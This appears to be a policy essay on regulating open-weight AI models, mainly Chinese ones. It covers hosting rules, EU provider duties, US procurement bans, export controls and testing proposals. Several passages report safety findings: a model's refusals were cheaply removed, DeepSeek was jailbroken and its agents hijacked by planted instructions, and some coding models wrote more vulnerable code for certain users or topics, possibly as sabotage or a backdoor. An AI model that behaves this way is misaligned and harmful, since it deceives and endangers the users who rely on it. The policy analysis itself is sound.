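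Hosts can almost completely prevent Chinese models from sending users' data to China, which worries many Americans. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, argues that the safety question is about who owns and runs the server, according to Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*. She is right about data. Airbnb, for example, told reporters that it used Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States. But the location of the server doesn't change how the model answers or prevent a customer from misusing it.

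Rules for hosts can also target a particular harm. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent. Regulators can act against a website that offers such a service because it has an address, an owner and usually a payment company. People who run an altered image model at home have no such website or payment company, so the police can find them only through the images they share or other evidence.

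### Companies that deploy a model

A company that builds an open-weight model into a product sells under its own name, so regulators can reach it more easily than a developer abroad. Under the EU's guidelines, if a developer clearly rules out the use of its model in the EU and another company still sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This way, someone is still responsible for the model in the EU when a foreign developer excludes the region. But the new provider must then give regulators documents about training that it didn't do and may know little about.

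A company that alters a model can also become its provider. The Commission's rough test is whether the company used more than a third as much computing as the original training. Anysphere would meet this threshold with Composer 2 if its further training of Kimi K2.5 used more than a third as much computing as Moonshot's original training. It would then have to document only its own changes, but a company that meets the threshold with a systemic-risk model must also test for and reduce risk. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold at present.

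Someone could strip a dangerous model of its refusals, the change that matters most for misuse, and stay far below the threshold. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400 of computing. At $3 an hour for each chip, that buys about 1,470 hours, or about 5 × 10^21 calculations if a chip does 10^15 useful calculations a second. For a model trained with 10^25 calculations, the threshold of a third is about 3.3 × 10^24, some 600 times as much. The Commission could still apply its general test of whether a change significantly affects the model's abilities or its systemic risk, but its guidelines give no example of a cheap change that would count.

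### Rules on government purchases

In the United States, officials have looked for a way to limit the use of Chinese models without banning them. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thinks a ban on freely available models could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. Daniel Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, adds that the administration may worry about harming start-ups that rely on Chinese models. Both suggest that the government instead discourage its suppliers from using Chinese AI and publish what it learns about the security risks.

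The government has begun to do this. An order made public in October 2026 barred DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published 12 recommendations, several of which go further. The committees want to ban all Chinese-developed models from federal systems and from work on federal contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. They also want to remove these models from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and stop organisations from buying them with federal cybersecurity grants. These are still recommendations, and the Republican chairmen who wrote them will lose their posts when Democrats take over the House in January.

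The evidence for treating Chinese models differently is mixed. In 2025, according to tests collected by the Manhattan Institute, CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks for getting round refusals, compared with 8% for American models. Agents built on DeepSeek were also about 12 times as likely to obey instructions that an attacker had planted. These results matter to a business whose customers may try the same tricks. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted such hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open weights alone don't explain the weakness.

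Other tests found that some Chinese models write less secure code when the prompt mentions certain subjects or users. The security company CrowdStrike reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen reported in June 2026 that three of four Chinese programming models wrote more vulnerable code when told that the user worked for the US government. This could be sabotage, or a side effect of training the models to avoid political subjects. The Manhattan Institute, which wants the United States to rely less on Chinese models, acknowledges that there is no public evidence of a backdoor planted by the Chinese state.

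The House committees warn that ordinary security tests may not detect such problems. Uren finds this part of their report "a bit handwavy", since any AI system might have hidden flaws and companies should plan for that wherever a model comes from. The committees could answer that if tests can't find a backdoor, a model's origin is one of the few warning signs left. That argument is reasonable for military and intelligence systems, where one hidden flaw could be disastrous, but weaker for a program that summarises calls to a food delivery company.

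A rule for such companies might require precautions like DoorDash's. The company told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, including actions the model proposes. It also checks that nobody has tampered with the model's files, accepts only secure file formats and uses several overlapping safeguards. These measures limit the damage from a bad model, whichever country it comes from. Large companies can afford them more easily than start-ups can, and the measures protect a company and its customers but do not affect criminals who use the same model.

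A ban based on origin also works only if people know where a model came from. Outsiders found from the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a Japanese model that the government's AI programme helped fund, that it was based on DeepSeek's V3. A federal contractor whose programmers use Cursor might not have known they were using a Kimi model. The committees group some of their recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Requiring suppliers to list the models in their products would help, as long as each supplier knew which models its own suppliers had used.

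### People who run their own copies

Breaking into a bank with an open-weight model run at home is the same crime as doing it with a hosted one. New rules for users would therefore add little in the worst cases, where the difficulty is finding the culprit. The House committees cite public reports that the program used in the South Korean bank attacks ran on a DeepSeek model, but that wouldn't show whether the attackers ran the model themselves or used a host that has records of their requests.

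Labeling rules also work poorly on private copies. Since August 2026, the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of business must disclose it. A hosted provider can add the mark to every image. Tse and colleagues point out that people who run their own models can leave it out, or alter the model to remove a mark that the developer built into the weights. The marks will therefore identify much of the content from honest companies but little from people who want to deceive. People may also trust unmarked fakes more because they expect AI images to carry a mark.

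A government could make it illegal to possess the weights of certain models. To enforce the law, it would have to search private computers for files that look like any others, and the people with the strongest reason to keep the weights would be the least likely to obey. In the United States, the law would face the same First Amendment objection as a general ban.

### What export controls can and cannot do

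Export controls require companies to get permission before sending certain goods or technology abroad. In a September 2026 *Lawfare* article, Khawam argues that these controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if applied at the right points in the supply chain (*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Published models are the hardest to control. American rules generally don't cover information that anyone can already obtain, and a licence requirement couldn't retrieve files that people have downloaded. Z.ai is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to it but not what it gives away, so Americans can still download GLM-5.3 freely. According to a Homeland Security Newswire article, open weights also let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence.

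Hosted models are easier to control, but the June 2026 order against Anthropic also affected users it didn't cover. The Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for all its customers, including Americans. A provider that checked every user's passport could have complied without cutting off Americans, but the checks would have reduced privacy and access, as described earlier for free accounts.

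Chips are the best-known target because a company can't copy them like a file. Limiting them makes it harder for Chinese developers to train new models and to serve many customers, as the service problems at Z.ai and Moonshot suggest. But developers can get around the limits by renting chips in other countries, and on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to stop this. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress want to add stricter controls to the yearly defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or giving it remote access to them. Congress had not settled the final text at the start of December.

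Chip policy has also changed. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. This uncertainty gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips even when American ones are better. Z.ai has already tested GLM-5.3-Flash entirely on Chinese chips. If enough developers do the same, American export limits will matter less.

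Congress has also considered penalties for distillation. Republican Bill Huizenga's Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would have the government identify companies in China and Russia that improperly copy American models. The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's blacklist or using emergency economic powers under a 1977 law, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. Sanctions could cut Moonshot off from American suppliers and paying customers. But Moonshot would lose no revenue from Airbnb or DoorDash, which had never paid a Chinese developer, and Kimi K3 would stay public.

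At best, these measures would slow the next generation of models, and the delay would help only if defenders used it to find and repair flaws.

### Proposals for testing before release

Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Tse and colleagues explain why the same test result should lead to different decisions for hosted and open-weight models. A provider's safeguards reduce the risk from a model it hosts, but people can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Suppose a model without safeguards would lead to 100 successful attacks a year, and a provider hosting it could stop 80 of them, leaving 20. An open-weight model would be equally safe only if it were weak enough to lead to 20 attacks a year without any safeguards.

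Nobody can estimate such numbers well, so a regulator would have to set limits on test scores and accept a wide margin of error. Published models can also become more dangerous with further training, as GLM-5.2 did. Regulators could account for this by requiring worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, though that would make testing more expensive.

The main objection is that the rule would apply only where governments adopt it. If the United States and the EU required tests while China didn't, American developers would publish less, and more people would use Chinese models. The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 is a partial answer, since a leading Chinese developer helped write it. It covers each stage from identifying risks to managing them after release, and replaces steps that depend on the developer's control over users. But it asks developers to consider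 where people will use a model and how well society could withstand an attack, and Tse and colleagues say a developer can't track this once the weights are public. A developer under pressure from investors could also ignore the framework.

### Proposals for more American open-weight models

Leading American developers want Congress to protect them from antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this protection if they publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes independent risk tests. Businesses could then plan around American releases as they now do around Chinese ones.

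The schedule and the tests could conflict. If a model due in March failed its test, the developer would have to publish late, substitute a weaker model or lose its protection, and each choice would give it a reason to press for an easier test. The institute admits that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the developers' own technology. The offer may also be worth less than it appears, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have already begun sharing information to detect copying. Congress would have to stop companies from using the protection to agree on prices or delay each other's products.

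The House committees recommend a "national American open-weight initiative" instead. Mint reports that it would combine publicly funded computing, shared facilities for testing models and "lawful access" to leading American models for training. This access would amount to permitted distillation. Developers like OpenAI and Anthropic might resist it because they would be helping to build a free competitor. The government would also have to decide what to pay them.

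Uren thinks the United States should build up its own open-weight models because American companies will otherwise keep using Chinese ones. Rogin and Frankel report that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the Select Committee, takes a similar view. The plan could reduce dependence on Chinese developers without banning their models. But if the new American models were stronger than the Chinese ones, criminals could download them too.
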